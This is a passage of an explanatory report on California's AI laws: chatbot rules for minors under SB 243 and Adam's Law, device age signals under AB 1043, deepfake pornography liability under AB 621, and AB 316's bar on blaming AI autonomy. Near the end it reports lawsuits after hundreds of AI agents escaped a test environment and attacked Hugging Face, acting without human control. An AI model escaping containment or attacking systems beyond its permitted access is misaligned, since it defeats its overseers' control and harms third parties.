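If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the final law lets it either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The June version of the bill would have required operators to notify a linked parent of a threat within 12 hours, and it covered a wider range of harms. Press reports have oversimplified these rules. For example, Lecher (2026) wrote in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*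 that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

The table compares the three measures. SB 243's column shows its rules for minors as they stand until the end of 2026.

| | SB 243 | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | Can meet social needs, including by sustaining a relationship | Combines memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Same as SB 243 |
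| Who counts as a minor | Users the operator knows are under 18 | The same until 2027, then anyone not reasonably determined to be an adult | Users identified by an age signal or reasonable determination, or else everyone |
| Forbidden conduct | Sexual images and direct urging, subject to "reasonable measures" | Offering a chatbot "foreseeably capable" of six kinds of harm | Fourteen behaviours, subject to "reasonable measures" |
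| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | $25,000 per violation; harmed children can sue, including for punitive damages | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional one; harmed children can sue for actual damages |

### AB 1064's list without its ban

Adam's Law revives most of AB 1064's list of harmful chatbot behaviors. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others. They must do the same to stop chatbots from discouraging a child from seeking help, and from diagnosing or treating a child unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device. The list does not include encouraging a child to break the law in general.

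The new law's provision on sexual content refers to "obscene matter" and sexual abuse material, while AB 1064 covered all sexually explicit interactions. But the new law also forbids simulating romantic interest in a child, which would cover much of what the narrower wording leaves out. It replaces AB 1064's rule against putting validation ahead of accuracy with one against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", so a chatbot can tell a seven-year-old that Santa is real.

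The "reasonable measures" standard addresses most of Newsom's objection. It lets operators whose chatbots sometimes fail defend themselves by showing that they took sensible precautions, which AB 1064 did not.

AB 1064 would not have covered the original version of the homework assistant from the earlier example, but Adam's Law probably does, because the assistant remembers the student and can discuss exam worries over several sessions. The company could still offer it to teenagers. For younger ones, it would have to turn off memory of past conversations by default, though it could probably keep the football examples, since the law exempts information that enables user preferences. It could also keep the check-in about stress if the assistant did not encourage students to rely on it for emotional support.

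However, the law gives companies a new reason to exclude minors. An operator that does so must check ages and publish a description of how it checks them, but it avoids most of the other duties (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). For a small company with few young users, exclusion may well be the cheapest option. Individual companies may therefore still ban minors, even though Newsom avoided a law that might have amounted to a ban.

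### A gap in early 2027

SB 243's rules for known minors remain in force through 31 December 2026. Adam's Law takes effect the next day and deletes them, but its own risk assessments, default settings and restrictions on chatbots' behaviour don't start until 1 July 2027. So for six months, California will apparently have neither set of rules. If the 15-year-old had her seven-hour conversation in March 2027, the operator would not have to remind her to take a break.

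She would still have SB 243's protections for all users, including the suicide protocol. The requirement in Adam's Law to determine users' ages also has no delayed start, so operators will have to identify minors months before they must give them most of the new protections.

The gap is probably an accident. TechNet had complained that the two laws would impose overlapping notices and different standards for sexual content, and the committee suggested aligning them. Legislators then removed SB 243's rules for minors but didn't delay the removal until the new rules took effect.

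### The objections to Adam's Law

TechNet argued that fixed time limits make little sense when the definition includes general assistants. A 17-year-old using one for schoolwork could reach the daily limit halfway through an essay. Parents can lift the limit only if their account is linked to the child's, so the objection still applies to teenagers whose parents can't or won't set up a linked account.

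Legislators did more to address complaints about cost. The June version required annual audits and risk assessments, which the American Innovators Network said would burden start-ups disproportionately. The final law requires an independent audit by 2029 and usually every two years after that, and exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. It also ties risk assessments to new releases and substantial changes. (The chaptered text contains two versions of the audit section. The one that should apply depends on AB 1405, a law on registering AI auditors that CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records as chaptered on 9 September.)

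TechNet also warned of "duplicative, inconsistent, and abusive litigation". Legislators dropped punitive damages from the bill in response to such concerns. A child who sues over emotional harm must now show serious emotional distress, and a claim for financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families therefore lose SB 243's guaranteed minimum damages for violations of the rules for minors, but public prosecutors can seek penalties without proving that a child was harmed.

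Objections to vague wording are harder to resolve. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that a ban on trying to "diagnose or treat" a child could cover ordinary, well-meant conversations, and that children differ too much for operators to judge what would severely harm "a reasonable child". Both phrases remain in the final text. The American Innovators Network added that the June version's ban on excessive sycophancy invited censorship and might violate the First Amendment. The final wording about flattery is easier to understand, but applying it still requires judging how much praise is excessive.

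The committee's staff doubted that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output when no person chose the words. They cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case on social media, that technology may weaken the link between an algorithm's output and a human's right to speak, but they acknowledged that courts were only beginning to address the question. Bauer-Kahan, one of the bill's authors, chairs the committee, so its analysis is best read as an argument for the law.

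### New York, the courts and Congress

Two child advocacy groups, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective, supported SB 1119 only if it borrowed from New York's S 9051, which they described as a recently passed bill that built on AB 1064's language. The committee suggested aligning the two bills to prohibit chatbots from simulating intimacy, affection or friendship with children. Under Adam's Law, a chatbot may not feign romantic interest in a child or claim a special understanding of them, but it may still act as a friend.

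No court or federal law appears to have displaced either of California's chatbot laws. Meta, TikTok and Google sued in federal court in November 2026, but their suit challenges the state's new restrictions on "addictive" social media, not the chatbot laws (Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). Congress could still override the chatbot laws through pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Adam's Law partly allows for this by stating that no operator has to violate federal law to comply.

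## What do the laws on age signals, deepfake pornography and AI liability do?

Adam's Law can protect minors only if operators know which users are minors, and it relies on AB 1043 to identify them. From 1 January 2027, AB 1043 makes phones and computers pass their users' age brackets to apps. AB 621 lets victims of deepfake pornography sue more people, and AB 316 removes one legal defense for companies whose AI causes harm. Neither of these two laws is specifically about chatbots.

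### How an age signal reaches an app

AB 1043, also called the Digital Age Assurance Act, changed before it even took effect. Wicks, its author, carried an amending bill, AB 1856, through the Legislature in 2026. Under the amended text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the age signal travels in four steps:

1. During account setup, the account holder states the birth date or age of the device's main user. The account holder must be an adult or, if the user is a minor, the user's parent or guardian.
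2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When someone downloads and opens an app, the developer must request the signal from the operating system or the app store.
4. The developer receives the bracket but not the birth date. From then on, the law treats the developer as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal.

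A developer must request a user's age signal and can't claim not to know the user's age after receiving it. These two requirements close the loophole that critics saw in SB 243's actual-knowledge rule.

If a developer has its own "clear and convincing" information that a user's age differs from the age signal, it must use that information instead. The developer may not share the signal with third parties for purposes the law doesn't require, or prompt users to change their stated age.

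Devices set up before 2027 have a later deadline, 1 July 2027. By then, operating systems must let the owners of these devices enter an age, and developers must request signals for most apps already installed. Setup on a new device must require an age, but the law doesn't require this for older devices. Many children already have phones, and if their parents don't enter an age, there may be no signal to send.

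Only the Attorney General can sue under AB 1043. The civil penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, so a developer that negligently failed to request signals for 1,000 children could owe $2.5 million.

### A stated age, not a verified one

AB 1043 relies on the age the account holder enters and requires no identity document, face scan or other check. If a 15-year-old sets up her own phone and claims to be 30, every app will receive a signal that she is an adult. Newsom's signing message, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025), loosely called the law a "much-needed system of age verification."

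Newsom described more accurately how the law would work, writing that parents could set up a child's device to send developers the child's age, which would help ensure that the child used suitable apps. The system therefore works best when parents want to use it. It is still an improvement on asking children their age in every app, since a parent usually has less reason to lie and has to answer only once.

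Utah, Texas and Louisiana have gone further than California. They require app stores to verify ages and block minors from downloading apps without a parent's approval, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. The Senate removed provisions on parental controls from California's bill. The final analysis, the California State Assembly's *AB 1043 (Wicks)* (2025), describes the more modest purpose of giving developers an age bracket they can rely on when other California laws require them to know one.

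Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap supported the bill, while Hollywood studios and streaming platforms lobbied heavily against it, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Newsom Says California Can ‘Continue to Lead in AI and Technology’*. In his message, Newsom explained why streaming services and video game developers objected. Many already had their own age systems, built for families who share one account and for profiles used on several devices. A signal about a device's main user doesn't suit those systems. If a family watches films on the father's tablet, the signal is "adult" even when a child is using it.

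Newsom asked the Legislature to fix this in 2026. AB 1856 does so by adding examples of the "clear and convincing" information that overrides an age signal. One example is the age an account holder has given for a subaccount, so a streaming service can rely on the age in a child's profile.

### Open-source systems and websites

AB 1856 began as a response to a different complaint, from Linux developers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. They worried about how the law would apply to open-source operating systems, which anyone may copy and change and which volunteers often maintain. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the Senate passed the bill 39–0 on 26 August and the Assembly accepted the changes 69–0 the next day. CalMatters records that the Secretary of State chaptered it as Chapter 184 of 2026 on 10 September, the day Newsom signed Adam's Law. Chaptering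 confirms that AB 1856 is law, though the CalMatters entry doesn't mention the governor's signature.

The exemption covers anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" on terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify the software. It doesn't name Linux or any particular licence, and large companies can qualify as easily as groups of volunteers. Phones running Android probably don't qualify, because although the core of Android is open source, most manufacturers add proprietary software that customers aren't allowed to modify.

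The words "or application" look like a drafting mistake. Apple and Microsoft both publish some open-source programs, so on a literal reading they might claim not to be operating system providers. A court would probably reject that argument because it would leave little of the law in effect.

The exemption applies only to operating system providers, so an app store or developer on Linux must still request a signal even though the operating system provider doesn't have to send one.

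A spring version of AB 1856 would also have made the law much wider by requiring all web browsers and websites to request and collect users' ages. EFF argued that this would compound the law's harm to free speech, privacy and security. The Senate removed the general requirement for browsers and websites before passing the bill. A developer's own website still matters if people can use it to create or log into an account for the same service as the app.

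The final version also forbids anyone from requesting a signal unless a law requires it, and explicitly requires app stores to obtain signals and pass them on. The 2025 text, California Civil Code section 1798.501, let developers ask an app store for a signal but did not require the store to provide one.

Nobody appears to have challenged AB 1043 in court so far, but EFF's objections suggest what a challenge might argue.

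### A phone for a 12-year-old

Suppose a mother sets up a new phone for her 12-year-old son in August 2027 and enters his real birth date. He downloads a companion chatbot app. When he opens it, the app requests the age signal and receives "under 13", so the operator has actual knowledge that he is a minor. The operator must apply the default settings that Adam's Law requires for minors or, if it doesn't allow minors, refuse him access.

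The same signal would have had much less effect in February 2027, because it would have arrived in the gap between SB 243's rules for minors and those of Adam's Law.

Suppose the mother enters her own birth date. The app receives "18 and over", and the operator may treat the boy as an adult. AB 1043 protects operating systems, app stores and developers from liability for a wrong signal if they tried in good faith to comply.

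That changes if the operator has better information. If the boy gave his real age when he created his chatbot account, the operator would probably have to use that age. The answer is less clear if he only tells the chatbot that he is in seventh grade. One remark could be a joke or part of a story, but weeks of conversation about his teachers and his thirteenth birthday would be harder to dismiss. Chatbot operators will face this problem more than most developers, because their users talk about themselves.

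The boy might also skip the app and open the chatbot in his phone's browser. If he logs into the account he uses in the app, the operator already knows his age bracket. If he has never installed the app, the operator gets no age signal under AB 1043, but Adam's Law still doesn't let it assume he is an adult. How well Adam's Law works in practice here will depend on what counts as a reasonable determination of age.

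### Who can be sued over deepfake pornography

California already let people sue those who made and published fake sexual images of them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), the chaptered text, now lets them sue anyone who:

- creates such material and intentionally publishes it;
- intentionally publishes material that someone else created; or
- knowingly facilitates either of these, or recklessly aids or abets it.

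For the first two, the victim must show that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person depicted either had not consented or was a minor when the material was created. A minor's consent is therefore not a defense.

AB 621 is especially strict with "deepfake pornography services", meaning websites and apps whose primary purpose is to create this material. It treats the owner of such a service as both creator and publisher, so the owner cannot argue that nothing was published if a user never posts the result. It also presumes that the owner knew the person depicted had not consented, unless the owner can produce that person's express written consent. A notice telling users not to upload pictures of people without permission is not a defence.

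Deepfake pornography services depend on other companies, such as web hosts and payment processors. A victim or public prosecutor can send such a company evidence that it is helping to keep one of these services running. The notice must name the service, describe what the company provides to it and include the sender's contact details. If the company doesn't take all necessary steps to stop helping the service within 30 days, the law presumes that it is knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding the abuse. A court can extend the deadline if police need more time to investigate.

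A victim who wins can recover the defendant's profits, plus either compensation for actual losses, including emotional distress, or a fixed sum of $1,500 to $50,000. If the defendant acted with malice, the maximum fixed sum is $250,000. The previous maximums were $30,000 and $150,000. The victim can also recover punitive damages and legal fees.

The Attorney General, district attorneys and other city and county prosecutors can also sue. They can recover $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if it was malicious, without proving that anyone suffered actual harm. This should help when victims are hard to identify or don't want to go to court.

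The law doesn't apply to conduct that federal law protects, including under Section 230, which generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. A web host that ignored a notice would probably try to rely on that protection. The law also exempts internet service providers that merely carry traffic, and material of legitimate public concern. California Civil Liberties Advocacy nonetheless opposed the bill over free speech and platform liability, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 621*.

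The two presumptions also don't cover general image generators that can produce fake nudes, because that isn't their "primary purpose". A victim could still sue the developer, but would have to prove, without either presumption, that it knowingly facilitated the deepfake or acted recklessly.

It is unclear whether anyone has sued under the provisions that AB 621 added. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2026 analysis of another bill, *AB 1705*, cites AB 621's definition of a deepfake pornography service.

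### The defence that AB 316 bars

AB 316 applies when someone sues over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm" (California *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule covers a company that trains a model, a start-up that adapts it and a business that puts it on its website. The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors, compares the rule to dog-bite cases, in which a negligent owner can't blame the dog.

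AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable or create a new claim. It was already in force when Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the death of Alice Carrier, and she still relied on established claims such as defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death (*Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026)).

The Raine case shows how much is left to argue about. Under AB 316, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that ChatGPT composed its messages to Adam Raine by itself, with no employee choosing the words. But its reported defence doesn't depend on that. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT did not cause his death, and that he had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025)). That is an argument about causation, which AB 316 expressly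 allows. It also allows evidence that someone else was at fault, which would include OpenAI's claim that Adam misused the product. (The Raines sued before AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the court may also have to decide whether it applies to them.)

Companies could use a third permitted argument, foreseeability, to bring back some of the barred defence. A company may not argue that its AI acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. In practice these can be nearly the same argument, especially with a language model whose answers its developers can't fully predict. The difference is that foreseeability shifts the focus to what the company tested, which warnings it received and whether it took reasonable care.

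These exceptions seem to have been concessions to the bill's opponents. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final text explicitly allows evidence on all three, and the Children's Advocacy Institute wrote that Senate amendments had removed the opposition.

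### Has any court accepted the defence, or used the law?

The Legislature knew of no case in which the barred defence had worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes one failed attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

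AB 316 therefore probably changed the outcome of few cases. No court had accepted the defence it bars, so that defence can't have been holding up many cases, although the Children's Advocacy Institute predicted that the law would reduce litigation by preventing years of motions and appeals. The law is better understood as a precaution, which may matter more as companies let AI agents do more without supervision.

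An obvious test of AB 316 came on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in July. Several hundred of the company's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. AB 316 allows this kind of argument. But the suit is based on the state's unfair competition law and public nuisance, not AB 316, which only limits what a defendant can argue.

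AB 316 could still come up when OpenAI answers the complaint, although the company might object that the law covers harm "to the plaintiff" and that the attack was on Hugging Face, not the state. So far OpenAI has not publicly blamed its agents' autonomy. Its spokesperson instead complained that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

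Four non-profit groups had filed a similar suit days earlier against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies, also under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) emphasises that AI agents acted "without human control". Without a rule like AB 316, the companies might have tried to use that description as a defence.

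It is unclear whether any court has applied AB 316. In August 2026 a federal appeals court independently took a similar position, ruling that under federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer. Techdirt (2026) pointed out that the hard part is determining which person accessed it.
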